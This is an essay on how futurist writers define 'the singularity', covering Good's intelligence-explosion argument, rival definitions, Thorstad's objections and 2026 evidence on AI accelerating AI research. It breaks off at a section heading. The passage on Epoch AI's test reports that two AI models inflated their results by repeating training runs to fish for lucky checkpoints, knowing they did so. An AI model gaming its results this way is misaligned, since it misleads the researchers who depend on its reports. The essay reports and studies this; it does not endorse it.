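# The Meanings of "the Singularity" in Futurist Writing

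## Where the term comes from and how its meanings have been sorted

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history that technology would cause. Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the founders of the payments company Stripe all said in 2026 that it had begun, but did not agree on what it was. Futurists, novelists and AI researchers have used the word for machines that improve themselves, a future nobody can predict, technology that keeps speeding up, a growth curve that reaches infinity on a certain date, a change in human beings, and the moment when people can no longer keep up.

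### Two borrowed images

The word came into futurism from mathematics and from the physics of black holes, and the two images suggest different claims.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, in the simplest case because its value grows without limit. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero. Its value is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it has no value when x is zero. Applied to history, the term describes some measure of progress, such as population or economic output, that grows toward infinity as a definite date approaches.

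Writers often call any fast growth exponential, but exponential growth never reaches such a date, because the quantity always takes the same time to double. In NSTA's *Exponential growth and doubling time*, an article for science teachers, a city takes ten years to grow from 100,000 people to 200,000. At the same doubling time, it needs ten more years to reach 400,000. A quantity that doubles every 32 years is about a thousand times its original size after 320 years, and it stays finite however long it grows.

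In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 32 years, the next 16, then 8, and so on. Each doubling uses up half of the remaining time, so an unlimited number fit within 32 + 16 + 8 + … = 64 years. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) gives the general formula, which becomes N(t) = 64 / (64 − t), with t in years, for a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles on this schedule. The denominator is zero at t = 64, which is the curve's finite-time singularity.

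| Size of the quantity | Year reached, exponential growth | Year reached, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 64 | 48 |
| 8 | 96 | 56 |
| 16 | 128 | 60 |
| 1,024 | 320 | 63.9 |
| Infinite | never | 64 |

An exponential quantity grows by the same percentage every year (dN/dt = kN). A hyperbolic quantity grows by a percentage that rises in proportion to its size (dN/dt = kN²), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy recounts that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues pointed out what extending such a curve forward implies for humanity.

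No real population becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic model must fail before the date at which it predicts infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, argues for reading such models with care rather than discarding them, since a curve can fit present growth well and stop being valid later. He also complains that the word "singularity" has misled people into assuming that a technological singularity must involve a literal infinity and dismissing the whole subject as unphysical, although few futurists, if any, believe in infinite progress.

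The other image comes from the black hole, which has two parts that are easy to confuse. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, describe a critical surface, the "horizon", beyond which no force can hold falling matter back. The collapse crushes the matter to indefinitely high density only some time after it has crossed that surface. The infinity is at the centre. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, but an observer who stays outside can receive no signal from within. A futurist who borrows the horizon is therefore making a claim about what people before an event can know of what lies beyond it, not about how steep any curve is.

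### From an obituary to a NASA symposium

Later writers trace the word to an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote *John von Neumann 1903-1957* for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

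The sentence is a paraphrase without quotation marks, and it leaves open which of the speakers chose the word, so the text doesn't support the usual practice of quoting it as von Neumann's own statement. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science, and it mentions neither intelligent machines nor a date. "Essential singularity" also has a technical sense, which both men would have known. It is a point near which a function settles toward no value, not even infinity. Ulam didn't indicate whether he meant it that way.

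The current use of "singularity" began with Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* under *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling" at the subject. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the resulting transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His point was that nobody can see past the event, which fits a black hole's horizon better than its centre.

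Vinge's worry in 1983 was partly professional. He thought the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers because it made it impossible to work out a realistic interstellar future. In his view, an author setting a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Other writers soon used the word differently. In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, which the dictionary also quotes, Marc Stiegler credits the idea to Vinge but describes a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. His definition does not involve superhuman minds.

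Vinge's fullest statement was a paper for the VISION-21 Symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes:

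- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human intellect.

All of these except biology depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his timing on how steadily it had improved over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the last thirty years. To avoid the same criticism, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

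Vinge's 1993 paper combines several meanings of the term. It begins with the acceleration of technology and gives superhuman intelligence as the cause of the coming change. Vinge then expects the new minds to produce still more intelligent ones at shorter and shorter intervals, a runaway that the British statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965. He also defines the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new ...". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential element. He read von Neumann as thinking of ordinary progress, and he wrote that without superhuman minds there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that standard, very fast progress under human direction would not count as a singularity, however much it changed daily life.

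Vinge told a writer named Kelly, in a remark that Elon University has preserved, that he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In his account, superhuman intelligence causes the event, but the name refers to human ignorance of what would follow. Much of the later disagreement over definitions is about whether a writer takes the term to mean superhuman intelligence or this unknowability.

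### Yudkowsky's three schools

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, distinguished three schools of thought about the Singularity that he believed people were mashing into "Singularity paste". He gave each school a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim. His essay appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research organisation then called the Singularity Institute.

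The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself. Its core claim is that people are therefore wrong to expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as they have already lived through. The strong claim adds that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions, including artificial intelligence, with fair precision.

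Yudkowsky named one advocate of the event horizon school, Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future shaped by better brains would differ in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as capable, which would make the future after superhuman intelligence absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play as well as it did.

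The intelligence explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky belong, starts from the observation that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In Yudkowsky's example, which involves no thinking machine, people with brain-computer interfaces use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong claim is that the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process grows instead of dying out. Its proponents expect the process to reach superintelligence quickly because it runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

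The three core claims are compatible, and Yudkowsky thought that they support one another. His complaint was that the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This conflicts with the strong event horizon claim because it predicts what superhuman minds will bring about. It also conflicts with the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve. The strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. The prediction that intelligence will rise rapidly until it meets physical limits concerns a period that is unpredictable under the strong event horizon claim.

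Yudkowsky held that the event horizon is the word's original meaning, since Vinge coined the term. This fits Vinge's *Omni* column but fits his 1993 paper less well, because the paper focuses on superhuman intelligence and treats the discarding of old models as one of its effects. Nikola Danaylov, who runs the website Singularity Weblog, objected in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) that Vinge's use of the term fits the event horizon and the intelligence explosion equally, and the 1993 paper supports his objection.

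The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, instead sorted the meanings by strictness. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense is Good's, in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones still. The strict sense requires speed and intelligence to become infinite. Chalmers illustrates it with computers that double in speed after every two years of design work. Once computers do the designing, each doubling halves the time the next one takes, so the intervals are 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite end of this series, and he adopts the moderate sense as the core meaning. This makes the event horizon a possible consequence of the singularity rather than part of its definition.

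### What the three schools leave out

Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. He too regarded three groupings as the main ones, and he credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with having noticed them in 1998, nine years before Yudkowsky's essay. Set against the three schools, his list looks like this:

| Sandberg's meaning | What happens | Nearest of the three schools |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Accelerating change |
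| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Accelerating change |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Intelligence explosion |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human minds appear, by whatever process | Intelligence explosion, in part |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Event horizon |
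| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | None |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays off until it causes a crisis | None |
| Inflexion point | Progress reaches its fastest rate and begins to slow | None |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast in finite time | None |

The emergence of superintelligence is only a partial match because it can happen without an intelligence explosion. Sandberg gives a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year and eventually passes the human level. The model involves no acceleration or feedback loop, but the crossing could still look sudden because people notice differences near their own level far more than differences among much weaker minds.

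A phase transition resembles the step from single cells to many-celled organisms, in which smaller units join into a larger one, specialise and come to depend on it. Some theorists expect human beings to form a global superorganism in the same way. The account is mostly qualitative, and without a detailed theory of how the units interact, theorists cannot use it to predict when the change would occur.

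The inflexion-point meaning of "singularity" is almost the reverse of the mathematical image. If there is a finite amount, K, of useful knowledge about nature, knowledge X might grow according to X′ = r(K − X)X, which at first looks exponential and later flattens out. Growth is fastest when X is half of K, so the singularity would fall at the moment when people had discovered half of what there is to discover. Yudkowsky had rejected an earlier version of this definition, from a document by the Extropians, a technology-minded group, arguing that a school of thought needs premises and conclusions as well as a definition. That complaint is fair against the bare definition but weaker against Sandberg's version, which derives a slowdown from a premise about the universe.

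Danaylov's list is longer but less orderly. Its seventeenth entry invites readers to supply their own definition, and Yudkowsky's entry is a classification. Several of the people on it never used the word in the passages quoted, including the novelist Samuel Butler and the mathematician Alan Turing, who both expected machines to overtake people. The list works better as a history of the idea than as a set of rival definitions. Still, it contains two themes missing from Yudkowsky's schools: dependence on machines and the transformation of human life. Ted Kaczynski, who waged a bombing campaign against modern technology, argued that people would hand over one decision after another because machines decided better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Such a loss of control could be slow, and it would not require machines to redesign themselves. The transformation of human life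 comes first in the definition that Danaylov quotes from Kurzweil, where the pace of change matters because it would alter everything from business to death.

Neither list has a separate entry for the meaning in Stiegler's story, change too fast for people to follow. That meaning has since become common. In *Fortune*, Kahn defines the singularity as the point when AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) instead defines it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Both articles report the same remarks by Altman.

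### AI takeoff

Sandberg noted that people also disagree about scale and speed. A singularity might be local, with one system or a small group rising suddenly, or it might involve the whole economy. It might happen on the timescale of computers, of human lives or of history. Researchers concerned with the risks of AI now discuss these questions under another name. AISafety.info, an introductory website about their work, reports that they no longer use "singularity" much, a term people have applied inconsistently.

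AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A hard takeoff is quick and sudden, and a soft one is gradual. But a takeoff can be both smooth and fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicts what he calls a slow takeoff, in which capabilities rise without a sudden jump but growth still becomes hyperbolic.

Takeoff is a narrower idea than the singularity because both of its end points are levels of machine ability. It covers only one of Vinge's four routes, intelligent computers, and leaves out biology, enhanced people, and networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users. It does not imply that the future becomes unpredictable, that technology as a whole has been accelerating for centuries, or that human beings change. A takeoff can also be slow, whereas many people who use the older term would hesitate to call a gradual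 change over several decades a singularity.

The term also doesn't specify what drives the change. An intelligence explosion is one possible cause of a hard takeoff, but according to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky has come to think that ordinary improvements by human engineers might produce a large enough leap before AI systems begin to redesign themselves. Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still expects a slow takeoff.

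## The view that self-improving machines are the singularity

Many people who work on AI use "singularity" to mean the runaway improvement that would begin once machines could design better machines. The idea goes back to Good's short argument of 1965. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), by Ramez Naam, a novelist and futurist who doubts the idea, describes belief in it as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people concerned with AI safety.

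### Good's argument

Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has five steps:

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition, the machine surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
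5. An intelligence explosion follows, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, but step 5 needs a further assumption. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, then that machine, as a better designer than people, should be able to design one better than itself. If its successor is a better designer than it is, the same reasoning applies again, and the series continues.

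However, Good's reasoning doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. A series of machines that scored 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on would improve forever without reaching 200. Good also had to assume that the gains don't shrink too quickly, but he didn't state this.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers stated the assumption in 2010. He also started from a weaker machine than Good did, one that merely matches human intelligence, so he needed a premise to get from there to a machine that surpasses people. He called any machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human AI+. His term AI++ means a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

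1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is such AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).

Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers events such as a war or a decision to stop the research.

The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to have a genius. Programming and machine learning seem extendible, because engineers can usually adjust a working system, enlarge it or train it for longer. An exact software copy of a human brain would be a harder case, since someone could make the copy without understanding how to improve it.

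Chalmers based the amplification premise on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and enough repetitions would lead to AI++.

### When the gains run away

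How far self-improvement goes depends heavily on the return from each generation. Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence, the first generation of self-improvement adds 10 points, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before.

| Generations | Each gain 1.2 times the last | Each gain 1.0 times the last | Each gain 0.8 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
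| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 174 | 150 | 134 |
| 10 | 360 | 200 | 145 |
| 20 | 1,967 | 300 | 149 |
| 50 | about 455,000 | 600 | just under 150 |

Suppose a machine scores 100, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is 1.2, the gains grow and the score rises faster each generation. If it is 1.0, the score rises by 10 points each time. If it is 0.8, every machine still designs a better one, as Good's reasoning requires, but the score never reaches 150. Under the proportionality thesis, the multiple is above 1.0. For example, if each generation is 10% better than the last, the scores are 110, 121 and 133.1, and each gain is 1.1 times the one before.

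The table counts generations, not years. If every generation takes a year, a multiple of 1.2 produces roughly exponential growth and no finite-time singularity. But more intelligent designers might also work faster, like the computers in Chalmers's example of ever quicker doublings. If the first generation took a year and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, even the steady 10-point gains would add up to infinity within five years. The series with the multiple of 0.8 would still stay below 150, however quickly the generations followed one another.

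Nick Bostrom put the question in continuous form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort, which he calls optimization power, divided by the difficulty of further improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. Let I stand for the machine's intelligence, and suppose the design effort rises in proportion to I. The outcome then depends on the difficulty:

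- If difficulty stays constant, dI/dt = kI, and growth is exponential.
- If difficulty falls as 1/I, dI/dt = kI², and growth is hyperbolic.
- If difficulty rises in proportion to I, dI/dt = k, and intelligence climbs in a straight line.

Bostrom's example of an explosion uses the second case. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

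### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks nobody has given good reasons to expect such growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants for the sake of argument that machines have general intelligence and may come close to the human level. He questions only whether their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to exceed human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. An intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and one that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350. He considers growth on the required scale so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence.

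Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies won approval for over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept up their regular doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up the difference with far more money and people. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

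The chip figures also weaken Bostrom's argument that improvement was getting easier. He assumed that computing systems doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant design effort, which would support his argument. But if the effort had to rise eighteenfold to sustain that pace, improvement was getting harder.

Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. New hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits would eventually matter too, since transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

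Thorstad also denies that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. This objection depends on the choice of scale, though. In the chess rating system, every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody has shown which scale measures the ability to design AI.

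Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with one comparison, in which a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, whereas the thesis has to hold over a long series of improvements. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

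### Replies to Thorstad

Several of the better replies to the paper appeared as comments on Riley Harris's summary of it for the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter pointed out that strong diminishing returns are compatible with hyperbolic growth, citing Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) on economic models in which ideas get harder to find. In those models, if AI can replace most human labour and the resulting output pays for more AI workers, the research workforce grows quickly enough to more than offset the rising difficulty.

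Suppose each improvement takes 20% more research than the last. If each generation of machines can do 30% more research per month than its predecessor, each improvement takes about 8% less time than the one before. If each generation can do only 10% more, each improvement takes about 9% longer, even though returns diminish at the same rate. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips shows how quickly research gets harder, but it comes from industries whose products did not themselves do research. A defender of the paper replied that diminishing returns were meant only as one reason to demand a strong argument from the other side, not as a decisive obstacle. That is fair, but whether improvements would speed up or slow down still has to be measured.

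Another commenter argued that a shortage of one input can often be offset with others. A laboratory short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Thorstad also understates what his arithmetic allows. A tenfold limit rules out infinite or endlessly accelerating progress, but research at ten times the present speed would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which most people would consider explosive.

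Another reply argues that humans must be close to the least intelligent creatures capable of designing something smarter than themselves, since their ancestors evolved no special talent for science. This gives some support to the extension premise, because it suggests that the human level is not a natural ceiling, but it doesn't show that later gains would stay as large. The same commenter asked what evidence, short of an actual intelligence explosion, would satisfy Thorstad. Measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research are an obvious candidate, and as of 2026 some are available.

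### Where recursive self-improvement stands

Leading AI companies already use their own systems to speed up research, and each generation helps to build the next, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The participants disagreed about how far this could go.

OpenAI has published figures on how much work its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, can do alone. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, in October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software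 that runs a finished model. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

A doubling in seven months is fast, but the figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and a share of completed tasks doesn't measure the rate of progress. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* made a similar point about earlier OpenAI figures. The company's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power, so it was hard to tell how much the agents had contributed. A human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

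Naam thinks benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have misled forecasters. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete inside companies with the length that forecasters infer from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark task, which usually has a clear goal and a checkable answer.

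#### Epoch AI's test of invention

Good's argument requires machines that can invent improvements, and the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models can do this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a model has to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

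GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its technique made training much slower. When the evaluators compared results after similar training times and excluded anything outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models reported inflated results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their records show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. If an automated researcher does this, human researchers have to check everything.

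Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. It still fell short of the original, so models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with one. The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye expect scores to rise, since recent models do far better than those of a year ago. By the standard of Good's fourth step, though, the tested models were worse machine designers than the people who devised the method.

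#### METR's study of Anthropic

The most informative newer evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as a whole. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

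METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

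Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public figures also concern well-defined tasks, and Naam thinks benchmarks on such tasks overstate the models' abilities.

The study doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result, because Owen and Bye tested whether a model could do a whole research project alone, whereas METR looked at human researchers with AI assistance. A model that can't invent a good training method may still write code, run experiments and find errors so quickly that the researchers using it invent more good methods. In that case, people are part of the improvement loop, which Good's argument doesn't cover.

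The size of the assistance matters for Thorstad's bottlenecks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, worked backwards from the doubled pace to the help that researchers must be getting. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in four steps:

1. Better models come from more computing power and from better methods. If methods alone account for the doubling, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times when the uncertainty is included.
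2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour.
3. The labour must therefore have grown by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required increase to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra treats the result as very uncertain because the equal weighting in the second step is a simplification and self-reports are weak evidence. If the result is roughly correct, both sides of the debate are partly right. Experiments remain a bottleneck, so a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress, but progress has still sped up.

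The pace of progress could double once and then hold steady, as when a factory buys better machines, so a doubling alone is not an explosion. Cotra argues that even holding the new rate requires more and more help from AI, because each idea is harder to find than the last and the human workforce grows no faster than before. If AI's help grows faster than that requires, progress keeps accelerating, and her simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no observed bottleneck or strong diminishing return would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

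Thorstad's objection to local evidence still applies, because one year at one company is weak evidence about a rise of several orders of magnitude. But it is better evidence than Turing's example, because it comes after about seventy years of AI research, when many of the easiest discoveries have already been made, and because the speed-up was measured rather than inferred from one man's career.

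Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability since 2023, and the best explanation seemed to be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. To show that machines are improving themselves, researchers must separate the machines' contribution from that of human ideas such as reasoning models, as METR attempted to do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, which may make this separation more difficult.

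### What self-improvement leaves open

This view defines the singularity by its cause, so claims about the consequences need separate arguments. If each machine designs a better one but each gain is 0.8 times the size of the last, anyone can calculate the limit of the improvement, so self-improvement alone doesn't make the future unpredictable. Human beings could also remain as they are while the machines improved. Self-improvement isn't enough for Vinge, who considered superhuman intelligence essential, because a series of small gains might stop below the human level.

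The connection with economic growth is just as weak. In the debate under Harris's summary, one commenter wanted to reserve "singularity" for an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, and thought people might remain firmly in control throughout. Thorstad's paper concerns machine intelligence and sets such economic claims aside. An AI company could double its rate of progress several times before this had much effect on national output, and an economy could grow very fast using the labour of machines that had stopped getting smarter.

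## The view that the singularity is the limit of prediction

Some writers use "singularity" to mean the unpredictability of the future itself, which self-improving machines would not necessarily cause. Vinge supplied the main argument for this prediction horizon. Forecasters have always been able to assume that the people who shape the future will think much as they do. That assumption fails once minds greater than human ones do the inventing. Foreseeing such a mind's inventions would require being as capable as it is, just as predicting Deep Blue's moves would require playing chess as well as Deep Blue. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the dictionary entry *Singularity*, Vinge said that the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

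The prediction horizon depends on superhuman minds that differ from human minds in kind, not only in speed. In his 1993 paper, Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks like a person but much faster, so that people could reach the same conclusions if they had enough time. He used "strong superhumanity" for a difference in kind, and illustrated it by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak form.

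### A working problem for novelists

Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology will make possible. Vinge thought they were perhaps the first to feel the difficulty, as "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place godlike powers millions of years ahead. By 1993, their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable much sooner, and even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a posthuman age.

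A novelist who spends a month on a puzzle can write a detective who solves it in a minute, which makes the detective weakly superhuman. But the novelist can't give the detective an idea that the novelist is unable to have.

Most writers avoid the problem by showing something else. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry on the *Singularity* describes several of their methods. Some raise an animal's intelligence instead of a person's, as Vinge did with a chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!" (1966). In *Accelerando* (2005), Charles Stross has characters who are still recognisably human watch from outside as the Solar System is remade. His *Singularity Sky* (2003) is set well after the event, and other novels end before it arrives. Stross did not welcome the challenge and called Vinge's idea "this enormous turd", according to *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl*, a chapter of Joshua Raulerson's book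 on singularity fiction.

### *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skips over the singularity. Its characters have "bobbles", impenetrable spheres inside which time stops, so a person can come out millions of years later without having aged. Some people are inside bobbles in the twenty-third century, when the rest of humanity disappears. Kirkus Reviews described the disappearance as sudden and inexplicable. Fifty million years later, Yelen Korolev and her assistant Marta try to gather the few survivors into a society large enough to last.

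The plot is a murder mystery. The novelist Jo Walton explains in Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009) that Marta is murdered by being left behind when the others jump forward in their bobbles. She grows old and dies alone on an empty Earth, leaving a diary that contains the crucial clue to the crime.

The survivors disagree about where everyone went. Raulerson's introduction to *Singularities* (2013) recounts theories of alien invasion, ecological crisis and nuclear war, all of which the novel rejects in favour of a singularity. The character who proposes it reasons from past trends. Progress had been exponential for two thousand years, and by 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself. By the middle of that century they could probably have achieved any goal they could state objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years after that, people would still have been striving for something,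 but "not what we could understand". Vinge never shows the event, so the survivors can only infer it.

The speech contains a forecast as well as an admission of ignorance. The character can't say what the vanished people wanted, but guesses how much they could do. In 1998 Vinge recalled making this guess somewhere, though he wasn't sure whether he had made it himself or given it to a character.

### Hanson's 1998 discussion

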